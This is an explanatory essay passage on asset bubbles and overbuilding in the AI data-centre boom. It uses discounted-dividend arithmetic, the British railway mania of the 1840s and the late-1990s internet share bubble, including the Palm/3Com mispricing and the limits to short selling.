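# Bubbles and overbuilding in AI investment: how long overpricing lasts and how it corrects

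## What a bubble is, what overbuilding is, and how to measure a correction

When a new technology arrives, investors buy shares in the companies that hope to profit from it, and those companies spend heavily on track, cable, factories or computers. A bubble is a period in which share prices are well above any reasonable estimate of what the shares are worth. Overbuilding means adding more productive capacity than customers will use at a price that repays its cost. The two often occur together, and since 2023 people have suspected both in artificial intelligence, where companies are building data centres at great expense and investors have bid up the shares.

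Overpricing and overbuilding can each happen without the other. The economist Richard Thaler gave an example of overpricing without construction in a 2016 discussion for Chicago Booth Review. A fund with the ticker symbol CUBA held assets such as cruise lines and Mexican companies, but nothing in Cuba. For years its shares had sold for 10 to 15% less than those holdings were worth. On the day President Obama announced an easing of relations with Cuba, the shares jumped to a 70% premium, although the holdings had not changed and nobody had built anything. The premium took about a year to disappear.

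An industry can also be overbuilt without its shares being overpriced. In a shipping glut, for example, freight rates are very low, much of a company's fleet barely earns enough to pay its crews, and its shares have lost most of their old price. If the new price matches the poor earnings to come, someone who buys today will get a fair return even though there are still too many ships.

### Fundamental value

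Fundamental value is what an asset is worth on the cash that investors can expect it to pay its owner, discounted to today. Discounting allows for delay and risk: if investors require a return of r a year, a payment of 1 due next year is worth 1/(1 + r) now. Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, gives the general definition, which is the sum of all expected future dividends, each discounted in this way. The sum becomes simple when the payment starts at D next year and grows at a constant rate g for ever:

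P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = D/(r − g)

The formula works only if g is below r. Otherwise the sum has no limit.

With D = 1, r = 8% and g = 5%, the share is worth 1/0.03, or 33.3. If expected growth falls to 4%, it is worth 1/0.04, or 25. A one-point change in the forecast lowers the price by a quarter, even if investors are rational both before and after. If expected growth falls to 3%, the value is 20, a drop of 40%. The price is this sensitive because so much of it depends on payments far in the future. In the first case, payments in the first ten years account for only about a quarter of the value.

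Raising the required return, r, from 8% to 9% while growth stays at 5% also lowers the price to 25. Eugene Fama, who argued against Thaler in their discussion, thinks investors' aversion to risk changes dramatically over time and is highest in bad periods, which would make r jump just when the news is worst. So a large fall in share prices does not by itself prove that there was a bubble.

A better check is to solve the formula for the growth rate that would justify a given price, which is g = r − D/P. At a price of 100, with the same D and r, the payment would have to grow by 7% a year for ever. If the economy grows more slowly than that, the payment would eventually exceed the whole economy, so the price is very hard to defend. The calculation for a young company has to allow for some years of fast growth followed by slower growth, but the aim is still to work out what would have to happen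 for the price to be right, and whether anyone has good reason to expect it.

A valuation can also go wrong through D. Fortune (2026) reported the worry that with AI "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves". A chip maker earns a great deal while its customers are building. If they are overbuilding, its earnings will shrink when they stop, and a share that looks cheap against this year's profit may be far too expensive. Overbuilding can therefore create a bubble that the usual price-to-earnings ratio does not reveal.

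### Can anyone identify a bubble before it ends?

Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, is best known for the hypothesis that market prices reflect all available information. Fama is critical of the word "bubble", defining it in the Nobel lecture, which Engsted quotes, as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Fama argued that researchers had found no reliable evidence that price declines are ever predictable. When Thaler proposed that a bubble is a price above any rational valuation, Fama asked how to test for that. Identifying the peak afterwards is easy, and Fama gives no credit for it, saying that "in hindsight, every price is wrong".

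Much of this is fair. If investors pay 33.3 expecting 5% growth and get 4%, we cannot tell from that one outcome whether they were foolish or made a sensible bet that lost.

But Fama's standard is stricter than most people need. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) studied run-ups, which are fast, large rises in an industry's share prices, whether or not they prove to be bubbles. They agree with Fama that average returns after a run-up are not unusually low. But they find that the probability of a crash, defined as a fall of at least 40% within two years, rises steeply with the size of the run-up.

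Both findings can be true at once. If an industry's shares are equally likely to gain 60% or lose 40% after a big run-up, the average result is an ordinary gain of 10%. But a bank that has lent against those shares gets none of the gain and may suffer much of the loss. A company that plans to pay for a factory by selling new shares over the next three years has a similar problem. For both, a higher risk of a crash is reason enough to act, even if nobody can be sure whether or when it will come.

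Engsted objects, on more technical grounds, that the absence of predictable declines does not rule out overpricing. In what economists call a rational bubble, buyers know that the price exceeds fundamental value but hold on because they expect the excess to grow fast enough to reward them. Suppose the excess is 10, the required return is 8%, and the excess has a one-in-ten chance of vanishing each year. If it survives the year, it must grow to 12, because 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is 8% more than 10. Expected returns are normal every year and nobody can predict the decline, yet the shares are overpriced throughout. It is doubtful that real markets work like this. Theory allows such bubbles only under strict conditions, and Greenwood and colleagues remark that recent evidence goes against the idea, but the example is enough to establish that overpricing can exist without predictable declines.

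In *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller instead defines a bubble by its cause. News of rising prices excites investors, and the excitement spreads from person to person. Most bubbles may well grow this way, but the definition is hard to apply to past booms because it depends on what investors felt. Comparing price with plausible cash payments is easier because it can start from financial accounts.

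Judgements made during a boom are therefore a matter of degree. In January 2026, Robin Greenwood told NPR's Planet Money that AI shares looked expensive, though less so than at the peak of past bubbles (Guo, 2026, *Are we in an AI bubble?*). His verdict was "early bubble", but he warned that the signs are not conclusive.

### Why companies overbuild, and why the excess lasts

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as track, cable, ships, buildings and chips. Time to build is the delay between ordering capacity and being able to use it. During that delay, any shortage continues, prices stay high and every firm in the industry sees the same reason to order. If customers want 10 units more than the industry can supply, and five firms each order 10, then 50 units arrive a few years later. Greenwood and Hanson's *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2013) models this kind of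 error in the shipping industry. In the model, shipowners read too much into a surge in demand and partly overlook the ships their rivals are ordering.

The delay can also lengthen when many buyers order at once. *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) examines this effect for cargo ships. Getting electricity is often the slow part of building an AI data centre. Grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years to secure (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026, *Financing the AI Buildout*).

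Gluts persist because most of the cost of capacity has already been spent once it is built. Suppose a plant costs $100 million, lasts 20 years and needs $5 million a year to run. An owner who requires an 8% return must take in about $15.2 million a year, with $10.2 million to recover the investment and earn that return, and $5 million for running costs. If too many plants open and prices fall by nearly half, revenue drops to $8 million. The plant has failed as an investment, but the owner keeps it open because running it leaves $3 million a year and closing it leaves nothing. Other owners do the same, so supply stays where it is, and competition can push prices down further, towards running cost. Closing makes financial sense only when revenue drops below $5 million, and even then some owners will wait, since shutting a plant and reopening it also cost money.

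Bankruptcy does not remove the plant either. If the first owner borrowed $60 million at 8% to build it, repaying the loan over 20 years would take about $6 million a year. The plant earns only $3 million a year, so the owner defaults. That income over 20 years is worth about $29 million at a discount rate of 8%, so the lenders sell the plant for that amount. The buyer then earns 8% at the same prices that left the first owner unable to repay the loan. The lenders and original shareholders have lost a lot of money, but customers can buy as much as before.

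Excess capacity lasts until demand catches up or the assets wear out, so its duration depends partly on their useful life. A ship or a railway line can serve for decades. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of that is for computing hardware, which becomes obsolete much sooner than the building around it.

### Four measures of a correction

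Four measures, each with its own size and duration, together describe a correction more fully than the fall in share prices does. People tend to date the end of a boom by that fall, but it leaves out most of what happens to the companies, their lenders and their customers.

| Measure | What to record | Sharp correction | Gradual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Fall in the industry's shares from their peak | At least 40% within two years (a crash) | A similar fall over a longer period, or years of flat prices while earnings catch up |
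| New investment | Fall in yearly capital spending from its peak | At least half within two years | A slower decline, or a long plateau |
| Defaults | Debt on which the industry's borrowers fail to pay | Most of the defaults within two years of the first large one | Failures spread over many years |
| Idle capacity | Capacity that stands unused, or earns little more than its running cost | Use and prices recover within two years of the worst point | The excess lasts longer than that |

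The 40% threshold comes from the research literature. The other thresholds are conventions, measured over the same two-year window so that they can be compared with it. "Sharp" refers to speed, and a gradual correction can be larger than a sharp one. In an example from Greenwood and colleagues, an industry loses 20% a year for four years. It is down 36% after two years, which is not a crash by their definition, and 59% after four.

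New investment usually cannot stop as fast as share prices can fall. If the owner of the $100 million plant has already spent $80 million when he learns it will be worth only $29 million, he should finish it, because the last $20 million buys something worth $29 million. An owner who has spent only $10 million should abandon the project, because finishing it would take another $90 million. How quickly capital spending drops therefore depends on how far along projects were when opinion changed and on the cost of breaking contracts.

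How many companies default depends on how they were financed. A company with long-term loans and cash in hand can lose money for years before it misses a payment, while one that must refinance soon may fail when its loans come due. Where shareholders paid for most of the building, there may be hardly any defaults however much was wasted, because the losses fall on shareholders.

Idle capacity is the hardest of the four to observe. Companies rarely publish it, and a plant can run all day at prices too low to ever repay the cost of building it. The table therefore includes both unused capacity and capacity that earns little more than its running cost.

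### Who builds, lends and buys in the AI boom

The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Van Nieuwerburgh puts their combined capital spending at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He gives a projection of over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that rent out AI chips and depend heavily on borrowing. The bond investor PIMCO places them in the high-yield market, where riskier borrowers raise money, while the hyperscalers can borrow as investment-grade companies. Nvidia and other chip makers supply the hardware, and property developers and infrastructure funds own many of the buildings and lease them out. Bond buyers took more than $100 billion of new hyperscaler debt in 2025, according to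 *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Banks, insurers and private credit funds (which lend outside the banking system) also provide money, often to separate companies whose debts stay largely off the hyperscalers' balance sheets. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy much of the computing. They had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, so they rented capacity through the hyperscalers and in effect relied on the hyperscalers' credit. At the end of the chain are the businesses and individuals who pay for AI services, and many investors depend on them in more ways than they may realise. Chicago Booth points out that an institution can hold technology shares, private credit and property debt, regard itself as diversified, and be exposed to AI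 demand through all of them.

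## British railways in the 1840s: shares fell first and building went on

Britain's first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1843 the country had about 2,000 miles of line. Private companies built the lines with money that came almost entirely from individuals, but Parliament had to approve each route because a company needed legal power to make landowners sell. By the mid-1840s the railways paid average dividends of 5 or 6% on the capital their shareholders had put in, and several lines paid 10%. Government bonds yielded about 3% at the time, and investors thought 5% a good return on company shares.

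Investors who remembered the 1830s also had a reason to hold their shares when prices fell. Railway shares had boomed in the middle of that decade and collapsed in 1837, but many lines begun during the boom did well once they opened. Andrew Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) describes the episode as a wildly speculative mania that nevertheless made money for investors.

Good harvests and low interest rates in 1843 and 1844 set off a second, larger boom. Fares fell, and traffic rose so quickly that the ten largest railways earned 41% more passenger revenue in 1846 than in 1843, with only 25% more track. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, built a weekly index of the established railways' shares. This index rose 72% from January 1843 to its peak on 8 August 1845, while an index of large companies in other industries rose 16%.

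Promoters rushed to found new companies. Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844 and 2,700 in 1845. That November The Times printed a list of 1,263 further projects, which would have cost £563 million, more than Britain's GDP for the year. Many duplicated one another or had no serious prospect of being built. The Railway Board had tried to steer Parliament towards a single national network, but it had ceased to exist in July. Parliament now tended to consider each line on its own.

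Share prices fell before most of the building had begun. The established railways' shares lost 18% between early August and the end of November 1845, as investors realised how many competing lines were coming, blight damaged the potato crop and interest rates rose. Prices then steadied for a year. In 1846 Parliament approved 4,538 miles of railway, the most in any year, from plans that promoters had submitted by the previous November. Work usually started about a year after approval and took several more years, so spending did not peak until 1847. According to Odlyzko, the railways then employed about twice as many construction labourers as the British Army had soldiers. His *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) gives the yearly figures.

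| Year | Railway investment (£m) | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 1,918 |
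| 1851 | 9.9 | 1.8% | 6,890 | 2,090 |

In 1847 railways absorbed half of all investment in the country. A financial panic that autumn hurt many banks and merchants, and critics blamed the railways for driving up interest rates, yet the companies spent more in 1848 than they had in 1846. Share prices had begun falling again in January 1847 and reached their lowest point in October 1849, after companies had slashed their dividends and shareholders had learned of the creative accounting of George Hudson, the most famous promoter of the day. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in one of Hudson's lines, the York and North Midland. The shares, originally priced at £50, had once reached £120 but were worth £20 at the end of 1849.

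### Partly paid shares and calls

Shareholders went on paying for construction while prices fell because many of them had already promised the money. A new railway company collected only part of the price of a share at the start.

1. The promoters offered a share of, say, £50, and the buyer paid a small deposit, say £5.
2. The company used the deposits to survey its route and seek Parliament's approval. Meanwhile the buyer could sell the partly paid share to someone else, who took on the duty to pay the rest.
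3. As work proceeded, the directors made "calls", which were demands for further instalments, until shareholders had paid the whole £50.

Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, likens partly paid railway shares to derivatives, because a small payment exposed the buyer to gains and losses on the whole share. Suppose a buyer has paid £5 towards a £50 share, and investors expect the share to be worth £60 once the line is finished. With £45 still to pay, the partly paid share is worth about £15, ignoring interest. The buyer's £5 has tripled in value, although the expected value of the finished share is only 20% above its issue price.

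| Expected value of the finished share | Value with £5 paid and £45 to pay | Gain or loss on the £5 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| £60 | £15 | +200% |
| £50 | £5 | 0 |
| £45 | £0 | −100% |
| £30 | −£15 | −400% |

Someone with £50 of savings could buy ten shares in this way and so commit herself to paying another £450. If she sold when investors expected each fully paid share to be worth £60, she made £100. If she held on and the expected value fell to £30, she could not give the shares away, because a new owner would have to pay another £45 for each one. If the company then called £5 a share every four months, she would have to pay £50 each time, as much as her original savings, for three years. By the end she would have paid £500 for shares worth £300.

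Many people had to sell other assets to meet the calls, and Campbell argues that the calls pushed share prices down. The arrangement also let promoters start many schemes at once, because the combined deposits came to far less than the cost of construction.

A half-built line, like the $100 million plant in the previous section, could be worth finishing even after it had proved a bad investment. According to Odlyzko, this is why investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845, even though shareholders were in despair.

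Odlyzko thinks shares would not have recovered even if construction had stopped, because the finished lines were never going to earn what investors expected. Many people at the time thought the calls were the whole problem and that stopping construction would bring shares back up.

### What investors could have worked out

By August 1846, anyone could add up the approved schemes and see that total investment in railways would reach at least £200 million by about 1850. Enthusiasts' plans implied £400 million. Investors talked of 10% dividends, which would require profits of £20 to £40 million a year. Even if running costs took only a third of revenue, customers would have to pay the railways £30 to £60 million a year, compared with £6 million in 1845.

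Odlyzko tests that hope with the industry's own forecasting method. Companies hired "traffic takers", who counted the coach passengers near a proposed route and assumed that a railway would carry twice as many. This had worked well for the lines of the 1830s. Applying the same method to the whole country gives a rough ceiling on the industry's annual revenue. Coach owners paid tax on their licensed capacity, which left good records, and a statistician had used these to estimate that passengers travelled a total of 358 million miles by coach in 1834. Doubling that and charging the usual two old pence a mile (a pound had 240) gives just under £6 million. Freight, in the same proportion to passenger revenue as in 1845, adds about £3 million, for a total of about £9 million. The traffic takers' forecasts for individual lines implied at least £24 million, probably because they had counted the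 same travellers for several different lines.

Dionysius Lardner, the author of a popular book on the steam engine, published a similar warning in time. He wrote in the Edinburgh Review in October 1846 that 9,000 miles of railway would need £27 million a year to pay even 5%, and that the number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He gave the point only about 200 words of a long article, but the Edinburgh Review was among the best-known reviews in Britain.

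Most investors believed that railway traffic had always exceeded forecasts. This was true of passenger numbers, but passengers made shorter journeys than forecasters had assumed, so revenue was no higher than forecast and often lower. On six prominent lines planned in 1836, revenue in 1843 was 80% of the forecast and construction had cost twice the estimate. The return was 4.5%, rather than the promised 10.3%.

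Odlyzko's argument relies partly on hindsight. An investor who trusted his ceiling of £9 million would have been too pessimistic, since the railways took £14.4 million in 1851, largely because freight grew much more than the traffic takers' method allowed. Still, £14.4 million was far short of £24 million, and Lardner's calculation did not depend on coaches. The evidence is strong that investors should have doubted a 10% dividend. It is less clear that they could have foreseen how bad the returns would be, because those resulted from several moderate errors multiplied together.

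The official forecasts for the new lines put profits at about 7% of capital. For example, a line expected to cost £100 would bring in £11.70 a year, with 40% of that going on running costs and £7 left as profit. Odlyzko estimates that construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue fell 30 to 40% short, and running costs took half of revenue. On those estimates, the same line would cost £150, bring in about £7.60 a year and make a profit of £3.80, a return of about 2.5%.

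Fraud and gullibility explain less of this than one might expect. *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) examines the accounting scholar Rob Bryer's theory that wealthy Londoners, with the government's help, used the boom to swindle middle-class investors in the provinces. Surviving investor records suggest otherwise. Very few of the investors look naive, and Charles Darwin, Charles Babbage and John Stuart Mill all bought railway shares. Railway insiders invested large sums and did no better than other experienced investors.

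### How far prices followed dividends

Campbell thinks the share prices were more reasonable than Odlyzko suggests. For each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he compared the established railways with 22 large companies in other industries, adjusting for differences in risk. Judged on their current dividends, the railways were too expensive in 80 of those weeks. When he also accounted for how much dividends grew over the next few years, he found no overpricing.

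So investors in 1845 were paying for dividend increases that did come. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, calculate that railway dividends rose from 4.7% of paid-in capital in 1843 to 7.0% in 1847, then fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850.

In an investment pamphlet of 1845, which Campbell quotes, a share's value is its yearly dividend divided by 4%, so a £100 share paying £6 is worth £150. By that rule, a drop in the dividend from £7 to £2.70 reduces the share's value from £175 to £67.50, or by 61%. Railway shares fell by almost exactly that much, so investors' failure to foresee the dividend cuts could explain the size of the fall, even if they never ignored dividends.

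Campbell calls this "myopic rationality", meaning that investors priced shares sensibly given their expectations, but those expectations were accurate only for the next few years. This fits the timing, because prices began to fall about two years before dividends did. But it does not show that the shares were worth what people paid, since someone who forecasts three years of dividends correctly and the next thirty badly can still pay far too much. Campbell's comparison also covers only companies that were already operating and paying dividends, and much of the wildest speculation was in new ones. The real disagreement between Campbell and Odlyzko is over whether investors' mistakes were excusable.

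A higher required return could also have lowered share prices, as the formula in the previous section shows. Investors might have demanded one if railways had become so large a part of the economy that their risks could no longer be avoided. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested this explanation in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* and found little evidence for it.

### Building to keep rivals out

Established railways, which had the most to lose from new competition, built most of the new track. Campbell and Turner compare the railways' position to a prisoner's dilemma. All of the companies might have been better off if none had expanded. But if a rival was about to build into a company's district, the company would lose less by building there first.

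The London and South Western was one company that faced this threat. In 1843 it had a monopoly of the 80-mile journey between London and Southampton. By 1850 the Great Western had built a short connecting line that let it compete for traffic along its rival's main line. A passenger could travel most of the way on Great Western trains and change at Basingstoke for the last 32 miles. The whole trip was only about eight miles longer than the direct route.

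Campbell and Turner used railway timetables to estimate how much competition the established companies would have faced if they had not merged or built new lines. On average, 85% of a company's routes had no alternative run by another company in 1843, and 66% had none in 1850. The 1850 figure would have been 55% if the companies had merged as they did but built nothing, and 46% if they had done neither. Among the 17 companies with usable accounts, those with 10% more track tended to have a return on capital about 3% higher, for example 3.4% instead of 3.3%.

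These results depend on the assumption that somebody else would have built the same lines. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, argues that the established railways began the expansion. If he is right, they were partly defending themselves against competition they had started. The sample is also small, at seventeen companies, and the stronger ones may have built more because they were already earning more.

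Even if each decision was sensible, the new lines earned very little. The average established company grew from 36 miles of track to 153, and much of the new track ran through thinly populated country or duplicated existing routes. Campbell and Turner cite an estimate that in 1850 the York and North Midland, Brontë's railway, returned 10.1% on shareholders' capital from its lines from before the boom and −0.3% from those added during it. Still, Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because so few people then understood how the economy grew.

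### The size and length of the correction

On the best-known index, share prices fell 64% from July 1845 to October 1849. Campbell and Turner put the fall at 66% by April 1850. Spread evenly over four and a quarter years, a 64% fall is a loss of about 38% every two years, just short of the 40% that defines a crash.

New investment started to fall two years after share prices did. It was down 44% two years after its 1847 peak and 70% after three years, then levelled off at around £10 million a year. This fall also counts as a gradual correction, but only narrowly.

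Few companies defaulted, because they had raised most of their money from shareholders. Odlyzko regards a small number of lines as effectively bankrupt, including the Edinburgh, Perth and Dundee, which could not pay the interest on its loans. Lenders almost always did well, and so did holders of preference shares, who were paid dividends before ordinary shareholders. Shareholders whose companies had sold or leased their lines to a larger railway usually did well too. The ordinary shareholders of the larger railways bore the cost.

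Trains ran on the new lines, so idle capacity has to be judged by earnings. Revenue per mile fell 27% from 1845 to 1848 and did not regain its 1845 level until 1856. Companies had little reason to close the weak lines in the meantime. A small group of new railways with accounts for 1850 earned only 1.9% on their capital, but their revenue of £1,565 a mile more than covered their running costs of £874 a mile.

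The track therefore stayed, and the network kept growing. Parliament had approved roughly 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, and companies had opened a little over half that much new line by 1852. The network reached over 10,000 miles by 1860 and about 24,000 in the early 1920s. Whether or not one accepts the theory that bubbles are a way to finance useful infrastructure, the public gained a great deal. Shareholders did not, as dividends recovered slowly during the 1850s and never came close to their earlier heights.

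The politician James Morrison predicted in 1846 that railway profits might reach £28 million a year in 20 or 30 years. Profits reached that level in 1875, about 25 years later than investors in the boom had needed. Even then, the railways were earning less than 5% on the capital invested.

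## Internet shares, 1995–2002: why overpricing lasted

American internet shares lost over half their value in five weeks in the spring of 2000, whereas British railway shares had taken more than four years to lose about two-thirds of theirs. Before the fall, internet shares had risen so fast for so long that anyone who bet against them too early risked ruin.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the exchange where most young technology companies listed, began 1995 at about 750. It stood at 1,114 in August 1996 and peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. By the end of 2000 it had fallen by half, more than enough to count as a crash. By October 2002 it was back at 1,114, as Pastor and Veronesi (2004) point out in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* That was 78% below its peak, which it did not close above until 2015. Telecoms companies' spending on new networks collapsed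 in the same period as the index.

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, sorted Nasdaq shares by the ratio of price to sales and found that the run-up and the crash happened mostly in the fifth with the highest ratios, which included most internet companies. In slides on the same research, they cite an estimate that earnings would have had to grow by about 3,000% in ten years, or 41% a year, to justify internet share prices. Even that estimate assumes that the companies already had the profit margins of established industries and that investors would accept a return of zero for those ten years.

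### Betting against a boom

Eugene Fama suggested in 1965 that sophisticated traders might burst a bubble before it got going. They would do so by short selling, which means borrowing a share and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price this way.

*DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) gives an index of internet shares that shows the risk of selling them short. Suppose a trader decided in November 1998 that these shares were far too expensive and sold $10,000 worth of them short.

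| Date | Internet share index (end of 1997 = 100) | Cost of buying back the borrowed shares |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 1998 | 200 | $10,000 |
| 30 November 1999 | 830 | $41,500 |
| 1 March 2000 | 1,030 | $51,500 |
| 30 April 2000 | 430 | $21,500 |
| End of 2000 | about 100 | about $5,000 |

The trader was right and would eventually have made about $5,000 before fees, but first she had to withstand a loss of $41,500 on a $10,000 bet. A buyer can lose only what he paid for a share, but a short seller's loss has no limit, and lenders demand more collateral as it grows.

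Investors often sum up this danger with a saying they credit to John Maynard Keynes: the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. The evidence that Keynes said it is poor. His biographer Robert Skidelsky believed it was apocryphal, according to Mother Jones. The earliest known appearance, according to the quotation site WIST (2017), is in a February 1993 Forbes column by the financial analyst A. Gary Shilling. The saying may be older, because a contributor to an online futures forum called it "an old trading saying" in a 1995 post. Barry Popik, who collects early uses of phrases, lists that post and one from January 1999 that credits Keynes.

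Quiggin (2003), in *Chasing quotes*, concluded that someone who spots a bubble should avoid owning the overpriced shares but not sell them short. This is sensible advice for one investor, but if all sceptics follow it, only optimists are left to set the price.

### Palm and 3Com

It is usually hard to prove that a share is overpriced, because people can disagree about its fundamental value. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, found a case they could prove without judging that value.

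3Com, a profitable maker of network equipment, owned Palm, which made handheld computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to give the remaining shares to 3Com shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share was therefore a claim on 1.525 Palm shares plus everything else 3Com owned, including more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

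Palm's shares went on sale at $38, jumped to $145, reached $165 and closed at $95.06. 3Com's shares fell from $104.13 the day before to close at $81.81, even though investors had just valued its largest asset, its stake in Palm, at far more than its bankers had expected.

| At the close on the first day | Per 3Com share |
|---|---|
| Value of the Palm shares to come (1.525 × $95.06) | $144.97 |
| Price of a 3Com share | $81.81 |
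| Implied value of the rest of 3Com | −$63.16 |

For the company as a whole, this came to about −$22 billion. The true figure could not be below zero, because a shareholder cannot owe money on an ordinary paid-up share. The Wall Street Journal ran two articles about the mistake the next day, and the New York Times ran one.

In theory, a trader could have made money from it with hardly any risk:

1. Buy 100 shares of 3Com for $8,181.
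2. Borrow 152.5 shares of Palm and sell them for $14,497, leaving $6,316 in hand.
3. Wait for 3Com to distribute its Palm shares, and use the 152.5 that arrive to repay the loan.
4. Keep the $6,316 and the 100 shares in what remains of 3Com.

The result did not depend on Palm's price in the meantime, but a short seller had to find Palm shares to borrow, and there were very few. Brokers and institutions with shares from the sale had generally agreed not to lend them straight away. 3Com could not easily lend its 95%, partly because doing so might have spoiled the tax treatment of the distribution. Individuals held many of the other shares, and brokers had no good system for lending those. Owners also traded so often that a short seller might have to return borrowed shares at any time.

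Short sellers eventually found shares to borrow. They had sold short the equivalent of 19% of Palm's publicly traded shares by mid-March, 45% a month later and 148% in July. The total can exceed 100% because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again. As short sales put more shares into circulation, Palm's price fell relative to 3Com's. The implied value of the rest of 3Com stayed negative for just over two months, until 3Com announced the tax authorities' approval of the plan and a date for the distribution.

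The risk that 3Com would cancel the distribution cannot fully explain why buyers preferred Palm shares, because they could have got the same exposure for less through options. An investor who buys a call option (the right to buy a share at a fixed price) and sells a put option (which gives someone else the right to sell him a share at that price) gains and loses as if he owned the share. On 17 March, when Palm cost $55.25, this combination provided the same exposure until November for $42.62, whatever 3Com decided. Yet many investors still bought the shares. Traders who used options to bet against Palm could sell at only $39.12, so most of the profit had disappeared before they began. Lamont made some money from these trades, but he and Thaler suspect that anyone investing millions would have moved the option prices.

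Income from lending shares does not explain Palm's price either. Some owners earned high fees by lending their shares, but the borrowers sold those shares to new buyers. At any moment, investors who were not lending owned as many shares as Palm had sold to the public, worth as much as $2.5 billion, and earned no fees on them.

Many buyers may have known nothing about options, or may have planned to sell within days. About 19% of Palm's tradable shares changed hands on an average day in the first month, though Nasdaq's counting method roughly doubles the true figure. Fund rules also played some part. One fund manager, speaking generally about such cases, told Lamont and Thaler that he could not switch to a cheaper parent company because he ran a growth fund and a cheap share was, by definition, a value share.

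The same mispricing occurred in sales other than Palm's. Lamont and Thaler examined all 18 similar sales they could find from 1996 to 2000, and six of the parent companies, all in technology, clearly had a negative implied value. In five of those six cases, the mispricing lasted at least two months.

But most internet shares were much easier to borrow than Palm's. On average, borrowing them cost only about one percentage point a year more than borrowing other shares, which was trivial compared with how far internet shares later fell. Traders could also have used options to bet cheaply against the whole internet sector, according to research that Schultz (2006) cites in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*. Other reasons must therefore explain why informed traders did not push prices down in the wider market.

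### Three models of why informed traders hold back

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 that other people's changing moods can be enough to make a bet risky. In their model, two assets pay the same certain dividend. One has a fixed price, while the price of the other depends on what buyers think of it. Some buyers are "noise traders", whose opinions are wrong by an amount that changes unpredictably. Informed traders know that the two assets pay the same, but they must close their positions after one period at whatever price they can get.

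Suppose both assets are worth 100, and noise traders have pushed one of them up to 120. An informed trader sells it short. When she has to buy it back a year later, its price is equally likely to be 90 or 140, so she either gains 30 or loses 20. Her average profit is 5. If she doubles the bet, the average profit rises to 10, but the possible loss rises to 40. The position she will choose is

x = m/(a·s²)

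where m is the average profit per share, s is the typical size of the surprise in the price (25 here) and a measures how much she dislikes risk. If noise traders' moods become twice as changeable, s doubles and she cuts her position to a quarter. When all the informed traders are this cautious, they sell too little to bring the price back to 100, although none of them has any doubt about what the asset is worth.

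The result depends on the trader's short horizon. If she could wait until a date when the two prices had to match, a temporary rise would not matter. Palm traders could expect such a date, so Lamont and Thaler think noise-trader risk was small there. But nobody could name a date when internet shares in general had to be correctly priced.

Professional traders have short horizons partly because most of them manage other people's money. Shleifer and Robert Vishny worked out the consequences in 1997. Suppose a fund with $100 million of clients' money sells short $40 million of internet shares that it correctly believes are worth $20 million. The price then rises by 50%. Buying the shares back would now cost $60 million, so the fund has lost $20 million and has $80 million left. Selling the shares short now offers a larger profit than before, but the clients see only the loss and withdraw $30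 million.

The fund now has $50 million of capital supporting a $60 million bet. To get back to its original ratio of 40%, it must cut the bet to $20 million by buying $40 million of the shares it thinks are overpriced. If the price then falls to fundamental value, the fund loses about $7 million in total. It would have made $20 million if its clients had left their money in the fund. Its forced purchases also help push the price up when it is already furthest from fundamental value.

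Julian Robertson, who ran Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge fund firms, refused to buy into the internet boom, and by the end of 1999 the firm had sold almost all its technology shares. In October 1999 Tiger doubled its notice period for withdrawals from three months to six, but according to Brunnermeier and Nagel, clients still withdrew about 25% of the assets in its Jaguar fund in the last quarter of the year. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing the fund, just as technology shares began to fall.

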